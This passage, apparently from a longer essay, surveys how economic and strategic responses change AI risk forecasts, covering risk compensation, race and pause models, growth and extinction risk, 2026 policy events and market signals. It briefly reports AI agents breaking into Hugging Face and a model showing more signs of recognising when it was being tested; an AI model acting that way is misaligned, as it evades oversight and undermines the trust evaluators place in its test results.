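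Biological attackers face physical limits too. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments have more chances to stop them early than to stop someone who needs only a computer. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is a form of avoidance. She also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many diseases. Defenders can prepare these before they know which threat will appear, so they don't have to do all the work during the buffer.

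Some of that time has probably passed. Toner argued that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's assessment of Deep Research, a tool it launched in February 2025. If open models trail by four to ten months in biology too, which is uncertain, they would have reached the same level by the end of 2025, so planners can't safely assume that the buffer still exists.

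### Resilience and the first catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to stop AI from spreading, partly because of what stopping it would require. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. Toner's argument about falling costs implies that no bottleneck would restrict access to a given level of AI capability for as long.

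The argument for resilience is most convincing where defenders can learn from small failures. Cyberattacks are frequent and most are survivable, so other organisations can learn from each one what to repair. The reply is that a catastrophic first event leaves no time to learn. If one attack would do 1,000 times the damage of an ordinary one, a 10% chance that it comes before defenders have adapted adds as much expected damage as 100 ordinary attacks. Bernardi and colleagues make a related point about harms that become permanent unless stopped early.

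This reply counts much more against waiting for harm before acting than against building resilience in advance. It also gives a reason to delay the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, which Toner supports even though she opposes trying to restrict them indefinitely. In the hospital example, doubling the buffer from four months to eight would let the team repair 800 flaws instead of 400. Doubling the team's repair rate would have the same effect, and doing both would let it repair all 1,000 in five of the eight months.

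## How developers and governments respond to risk

AI developers and the governments that regulate them also adjust to risk. Estimates of what a new safety technique will achieve usually assume that developers will keep building the same systems, which makes the future look too safe. Estimates of the harm a new system will do often overstate the danger by assuming that nobody will delay or restrict it.

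### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, dual brakes, padded instrument panels and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that the rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers took more risks and crashed more often, even though crashes had become less deadly for people inside the car. Robertson criticised the study in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), and summarised its finding as fewer deaths inside cars and more outside them. Economists call the drivers' response risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

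Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering improvements far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said his critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the response. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offset but relied on aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers behaved.

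The effect seems to be larger in motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers can gain more from speed than commuters do, because going slightly faster may win a race but saves a commuter only a minute or two. AI developers are more like racing drivers if they believe that the first to reach some capability will win a large prize.

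### Half the risk, twice the capability

Suppose each unit of AI capability adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and a developer deploys two units, for a total risk of 20%. A new safety technique then halves the risk per unit to 5 points. If the developer still deploys two units, the total falls to 10%, but if it uses the safety gain to deploy four, the total returns to 20%.

A developer could also take on more risk than it intended. If it wrongly believed that a safety technique had cut the risk to 2.5 percentage points per unit, it might deploy eight units, expecting a total risk of 20%, when the true risk would be 40%.

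Philip Trammell, an economist, worked out when a developer would choose to do this in *Notes on risk compensation*. In his model, deploying capability *C* is worth *C* + *k* to the developer if no catastrophe follows, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. So *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. With safety work *S*, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The developer does best by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or no AI at all if *S* is below *k*. Once it deploys anything:

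**chance of avoiding a catastrophe = e^(k/S − 1)**

If *k* is zero, the chance is 37% however much safety work anyone does. If *k* is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table sets *k* at 1. Its last column adds a limit of 3 on useful capability:

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe, no limit | Chance with capability limited to 3 |
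|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 83% |

In the first row, the technology is too dangerous to use, as early aircraft were. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Flying became much safer because airlines gain little from flying recklessly, so they had little reason to offset safety improvements by taking more risks. The last column shows the same pattern.

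Trammell's example in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. It makes models more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI.

### When competition uses up a safety gain

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which several competing firms each trade safety against performance. A safety discovery lets a firm have more safety at the same performance, or more performance at the same safety, and a firm that chooses more performance is more likely to beat its rivals.

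How much of the gain survives depends mainly on how close firms are to the highest performance they can practically reach. If they are far below it because they are holding back for safety's sake, competition can use up the whole gain. If they are already at the limit, they have no way to trade safety for performance, and the discovery reduces risk in full. A large discovery can take firms from the first situation to the second, in which case they offset only part of it. Small safety improvements therefore help most, oddly, when firms are reckless. (If the discovery also raises the limit, some offset returns. In a special case total risk even rises, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.)

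According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power can also make competing developers either safer or less safe, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra compute.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much AI labs offset safety gains by moving faster. In its scenario, three labs race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, the labs raise the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%.

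Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain, which corresponds to an f of about −0.35 to −0.5 in the feedback formula. Because the inputs are judgements, the result illustrates a partial offset but can't establish its size in the real industry.

### How a race lowers safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team starts with some capability and can raise its score by cutting safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance that no disaster follows. The model also includes enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

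Suppose everyone knows the leader's advantage, Δ, and each point of safety a team gives up adds a point to its score. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. A safe victory is worth 1, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ on average. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses:

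**leader's safety = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1**

| Leader's advantage, Δ | Disaster risk at e = 0.25 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Races are most dangerous when they are close and the teams are hostile to each other. A policy that helps the runner-up catch up would increase the risk, even if it didn't directly make any system more dangerous, because the leader would respond by taking fewer safety precautions.

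A laggard in an AI race may be a bigger problem than a leader that cuts safety to stay ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players also responded to their opponent's last move, so one unsafe choice could lead to another. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model rival states and find that an only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. When the rivals are very hostile, a capable laggard may use it before catching up.

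*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide them. In a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, summarised by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed when there are more firms. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

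### If one developer pauses

A pause by the leading lab delays the most advanced AI only until a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses that estimate as the limit on how long a country can delay. On these figures, a three-year pause would delay the most advanced AI by only about a year, rather than the three years expected if rivals' behaviour stayed fixed, and a possibly less careful developer would then be in front.

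If only the leading developer pauses, a rival could take longer than the present gap to catch up, because some of its progress may come from copying the leader. A rival six months behind would need six months at its current pace. If half of that pace came from copying, it would need a year once there was nothing new to copy. The pause would slow rivals less if they did most of their own research.

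Chips that accumulate during a pause speed up research afterward, which offsets part of the delay. In Gan's model, compute quadruples each year, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Suppose a lab pauses for a year at the start of the 18-month race, then puts half its compute into capability research as before. Development then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the year-long pause delays the end of the race by only about five months.

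A regulator could prevent this by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research. After a one-year pause, a lab needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to match its original pace, and it could put the rest into safety research. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so the benefit is unknown. Gan's calculation also leaves out any effect of the pause on the growth of compute. Investors who expected a long pause would probably order fewer chips, although customers would still pay to use existing models.

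Rivals might also slow down because the danger is shared. In Gan's race model, when one of three labs almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of compute they devote to it from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three labs followed the same rule, the risk would fall to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of that reduction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that one firm's credible commitment to caution leads its competitors to slow down.

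In Gan's model, when one lab slows a little, the others also slow if the winner's prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, but speed up if it is small. A purely voluntary agreement among all the labs to slow down would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by secretly speeding up.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so this would work less well. Publishing would also give attackers dangerous capabilities sooner, a risk Gan's model doesn't include.

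### Faster growth and long-run survival

Pauses assume that slower development is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that the opposite is often true when technology as a whole speeds up. They add up the risk by level of technology:

**cumulative risk = yearly risk at each level × years spent at that level, summed over all levels**

Suppose the world has to pass through three stages of 20 years each, with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, then 0.5%, then 0.1%, before it becomes safe. The total risk is about 13%. If development is twice as fast, each stage lasts 10 years and the total risk is about 7%. People living in the second decade would face five times the yearly risk they would have faced at the slower pace, so the acceleration would look like a mistake to them. If growth stopped at any stage, that stage's yearly risk would continue until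 extinction was practically certain.

The argument depends on society eventually becoming safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect because richer societies buy more safety. In their model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When it is above 1, each doubling is worth less than the last, and the yearly risk rises at first as technology advances, then falls towards zero as a rich society gives up more consumption for safety. In their main example, γ is 1.5, today's risk is 0.1% a year, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

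This gain depends on all technologies speeding up together. If AI development speeds up while the means of controlling it improve at their old pace, the speedup can raise the total risk. This could easily happen with transformative AI.

The danger also has to come from having technologies, as with a stock of nuclear weapons. If it comes from developing them, and each experiment carries a fixed risk, faster development doesn't change the total risk before policy responds. If simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than successive ones, faster development increases the total risk. Good policy can change this, because some protections, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, cover many experiments at once.

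Policy has to respond reasonably well to the danger, too. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of losing to a rival can drive dangerous spending no matter how rich the rivals are. The race models support that objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can reverse their result, and they say the result is no reason to oppose regulation of risky technologies. In the abstract of a 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

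Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks instead how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can stop using it at any time and be safe. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. When γ is 1, the best time to stop is after 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 years, or 40. The same comparison of survival and final consumption gives a very different answer when γ is 2:

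| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |

The first row matches a result from Jones's model reported by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, in which people accept a one-in-three chance that AI kills everyone in return for a 50-fold rise in consumption. At a yearly risk of 2%, people with the same preferences wouldn't use AI at all.

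In both Jones's account and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is high, richer people value survival more than further consumption. This favours an early stop in Jones's account, which assumes that stopping makes people safe. It favours growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, because their main model assumes that the danger remains after a stop.

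*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a society that can learn about a new technology's dangers while it delays adoption, and finds that adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose by adopting before the risks are clear. Firms that don't bear all the damage won't choose the right pace on their own. Faster progress can therefore justify a stricter policy, but it doesn't ensure that governments will enact one.

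### What companies and governments did in 2026

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Shelving the model probably lowered risk, and a forecast that assumed OpenAI would release every model it trained would have missed that. But the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI said the new model scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good scores less reassuring.

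Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February, which the Center for AI Safety criticised in a November statement with over 1,000 signatures. Dropping the commitments probably raised risk, because it made a pause less likely and removed a commitment that rivals might have matched. The increase is smaller than it would be if rivals' behaviour were fixed, since they could have overtaken Anthropic during a pause. A forecaster who had treated the commitments as permanent would have overestimated the industry's restraint.

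On 29 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, its terms include internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by independent board committees. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. It could lower risk by increasing safety work, but labs would still gain as much from racing. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25% would lower the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also put more into capability research.

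Some state laws came before the incidents. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January, but it didn't prevent the July break-in. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the August rate. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires independent audits, but only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws should lower risk somewhat by exposing problems earlier, though the penalties are small and the audits start late.

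The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, which would be about $1.2 billion for OpenAI. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, nearly five months after the break-in. The threat of a fine may already have made developers more careful, but no one has measured that effect. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, strict rules on released models could lead developers to keep dangerous systems longer in internal use, which is where the July incident began.

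On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that labs agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability until they can show adequate safeguards. Labs would measure a model's ability by how well it predicts text. Such an agreement would avoid the main weakness of a one-sided pause. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that labs could easily game this measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

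## How trend forecasts, expert corrections and market prices have fared

Estimating every response separately, from electricians' wages to rival labs' pauses, takes a lot of work, so forecasters often extend a past trend, ask experts to correct it, or look at market prices instead. Those prices should reflect whatever investors know about all the responses together.

### What a trend already includes

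Extending a trend line often takes economic responses into account implicitly, even though it looks like partial-equilibrium reasoning. Chip prices, wages and electricity bills could all change while training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, so that growth rate already reflects the shortages that slowed it and the investment that sped it up. Someone who extends the line assumes that these responses will stay about as strong as before.

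Forecasters can therefore easily count a response twice. Suppose the demand for electricians at a fixed wage rises by 30% every year, but rising wages hold the growth in hours to 10%. The 10% trend already includes the effect of rising wages, so a forecaster who extends it and then lowers it because wages will rise subtracts that effect twice. With the feedback strength of −2 from the earlier example, the forecast would be 3.3% instead of the correct 10%.

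A trend breaks when a response changes in size or kind, and the break can be upward as well as downward. For example, once apprentices can qualify in time, hours grow by 24% a year, even though demand is rising no faster than before.

To tell a stable trend from one that is close to a break, we can list what has kept it going and work out how long each source can last. If the growing quantity uses up a share of something limited:

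**years left = ln(1 / share) / ln(growth factor of the quantity / growth factor of the limit)**

For example, Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. It was $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. That equals 13.7% of US private fixed investment, which is what businesses and households spend on buildings, equipment and software. The five firms' spending is doubling each year while the total grows about 2%, so on this trend the two would be equal in three years. (The share is approximate, because some of the spending is abroad.)

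Well before then, the five firms would have to outbid housebuilders and factories for money, workers and materials. They had much less effect on those markets in 2022, when their share was 3.3%, so the past trend reflects little of this competition.

A trend may continue past a limit that falls within the forecast period, because people look for ways around limits, as they did with training data. But the forecaster then has to estimate those responses separately, and must do the same for any new amplifying response that has begun, such as AI that speeds up AI research. If there is no such limit or new response, extending the trend line is usually safer than building a model from guessed elasticities.

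### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that four sources of AI progress would last until 2028, and estimated what AI would be able to do as a result by the end of 2026. In August he joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares these and other forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

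| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
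| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what those leaders predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

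The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was around 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

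Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. Each doubling of a low score takes roughly the same effort, so a score that has just risen from 2% to 4% can reach 8% with about the same effort again. Someone who expects another two-point gain will predict 6% instead.

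There are two reasons to discount the record a little. First, Todd wrote before the end of 2026, when many of the forecasts were due. A forecast of 32% could be proved too low by October, but not too high until the year ended, so an early check finds more underestimates than a final one would. This can't explain a gap as large as 32% against 94%. Second, the tests measure closely related abilities, so several misses on them are weaker evidence than the same number of misses on unrelated tests.

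The track record also depends on which forecasts are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent public predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September came true. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also overestimated the pace overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised that to 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

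Some revenue forecasts have also been too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections, and Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Forecasters who underestimate AI's abilities don't necessarily underestimate its effect on the economy.

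### How experts get from ability to growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and about 3% of invited experts completed it.

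Participants gave the probability of three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The participants then forecast the US economy, both overall and assuming a particular scenario:

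| Median forecast | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force in 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The labour-force share is now about 62%. Economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even with slow AI progress, so they attributed a little over half of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI. Even so, no group's median growth forecast is close to the 30% that some researchers think possible.

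For 2025–2029, the economists' median growth forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the probabilities they gave each scenario yields about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. Todd's findings suggest that they gave rapid progress too low a probability. If we raise it from 14% to 50% and shrink the other two in proportion, the forecast rises only to 2.8%. These economists therefore differ from people who expect explosive growth mainly in how they think the economy responds to AI progress.

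Karger and colleagues found that economists' differences over which scenario would happen explained 0.3% of the variance in their near-term growth forecasts, and differences over growth within a scenario explained 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham's conclusion that forecasters disagree mainly about AI. But two economists who both imagine rapid progress may imagine different AI systems, in which case some of their disagreement about growth within that scenario is about AI.

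The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. These factors do dampen growth, but the growth trend already reflects the slow adoption of earlier technologies. Machines that can replace people in most tasks are not part of that trend, and they would remove the scarcity of workers that has limited growth until now. The economists may have relied too much on the trend, and the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question. The first of their growth forecasts can't be scored until 2030.

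### What interest rates should reveal

Investors lose money if they overlook an important response, so market prices could summarise all the responses better than a survey does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, looked for such a summary in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and interest rates rise. A simple version of the standard formula is:

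**real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth rate + yearly risk of extinction**

As before, a higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth were 30%, the rate would be 31%.

Chow and colleagues find that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, using data on inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. In the forum post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

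Low rates are weaker evidence when investors are unsure. Suppose they think growth of 30% a year will either start in ten years or never start. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth almost nothing to them if it does, because they will be so rich by then. The price therefore depends almost entirely on the other possibility:

| Chance of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
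| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would also give 3.3%. In May 2026 the US government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.7%. By this method, investors see no chance of explosive growth if the yield without AI would have been 2.7%, and a 19% chance if it would have been 2.0%. Nobody knows the yield without AI that precisely. The low yield is good evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but hardly any evidence against their seeing a one-in-ten chance of it.

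Interest rates could also stay low because the gains from AI are uncertain or unequal. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more to be safe. If most of the gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income, the supply of savings rises. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that different kinds of economic growth affect saving differently. Cheaper versions of today's goods would give people less reason to save, but treatments that added decades of healthy life might give them more.

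Interest rates could rise further if people compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives because they expect wealth to determine who controls AI labour. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models this competition, and in some of its scenarios one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16% well before the technology exists.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how US government bond yields moved around 30 release dates of major AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

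In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, each AI release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, the opposite of what the interest-rate argument predicts for good news about AI. Over 30 releases, the decline would total about 1.5 points, which is most of the economy's normal growth. Unless other news offset it, the model is probably missing something.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues that faster productivity growth makes government debt more valuable because of the way the government taxes and spends. If so, good news about AI could lower yields even if investors expected faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't distinguish this explanation from others. Any explanation also has to account for a pattern they cite, that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open ones. *Market Beliefs about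 Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on their test to investigate this difference.

### Reading productivity from investment

Wachter and Wachter use companies' spending on data centres to infer how much more productive managers think AI has become. They reason that a profitable company wouldn't build so many data centres unless it expected them to earn more than the old ones did.

The five firms invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced equipment that wore out at 25% a year, which implies a stock of $620 billion. If productivity then rises *m* times, firms want *m* times as much equipment. In the first year they buy the extra equipment and replace what wore out. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock:

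**four years' investment = $620 billion × (1.75m − 0.75)**

Actual and projected investment for 2024–2027 totals $2,452 billion, which makes *m* about 2.7. The AI sector produced only about 3% of output beforehand, so this raises GDP by 5% by 2030 if nothing else changes. That is still several times Acemoglu's estimate for a whole decade.

Wachter and Wachter also consider further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years. One more jump would raise the gain to 20%, and two would raise it to 58%. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the investment data support only the first jump. In their model, real interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point because the uncertainty makes people save more, so rates can stay fairly low even when expected growth is fast.

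The method measures what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed. AI firms may also overinvest because each hopes to win the same market. If half of the $2,452 billion were a mistake, *m* would be only 1.6. Managers could also be too cautious and invest too little, in which case *m* would be higher than 2.7.

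### What a fall in share prices can reveal

The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026) reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Some people will judge the technology by falls like these.

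A small change in expectations can cause a fall of that size. In the simplest model of share prices:

**share price = next year's dividend / (return that investors require − expected growth in dividends)**

In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, so the formula's denominator, the required return minus expected dividend growth, was about 1.06 percentage points. The price drops by 12% if that gap widens to 1.20 points. For that to happen, investors need only expect dividends to grow 6.80% a year instead of 6.94%, or require a return of 8.14% instead of 8.00%. We can't tell from the price alone which of these happened.

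In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. None of these worries requires AI to be less capable than investors had thought. Shareholders could lose money even if AI exceeds expectations, if competition forces companies to pass the gains on to customers. According to Chow and colleagues, faster growth also has an ambiguous effect on share prices, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount them.

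A fall in share prices shows that investors are less willing to pay for a claim on companies' profits. To find out why, economists would need to compare many falls, as Andrews and Farboodi did with model releases, or look at prices that respond differently to each possible cause. For instance, if financing were the cause, AI companies' borrowing costs should rise relative to the government's. Part of a fall may also come from traders who treat other people's selling as news about AI.

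Lower share prices can also change how much companies build, since the largest cloud firms now need outside money. If the five firms kept their 2027 spending at the 2026 level instead of raising it to $1,090 billion, Wachter and Wachter's method would estimate the rise in AI productivity at 2.4 times instead of 2.7, even if the technology worked just as well.

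## Models that let AI and the economy respond to each other

Forecasters can include many responses at once by writing them as equations and having a computer find the investment, output and prices that satisfy them all. Climate economists do this with integrated assessment models, which link a physical process to an economic one so that each affects the other. Epoch AI's GATE is a model of this kind for AI. It includes economic growth funding better AI, but not wages or prices. A model from the Anthropic Institute includes wages and unemployment, but its users decide in advance how fast AI improves.

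### GATE: investment buys compute

*GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, describes the world economy as a loop. Investment buys compute, compute and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment.

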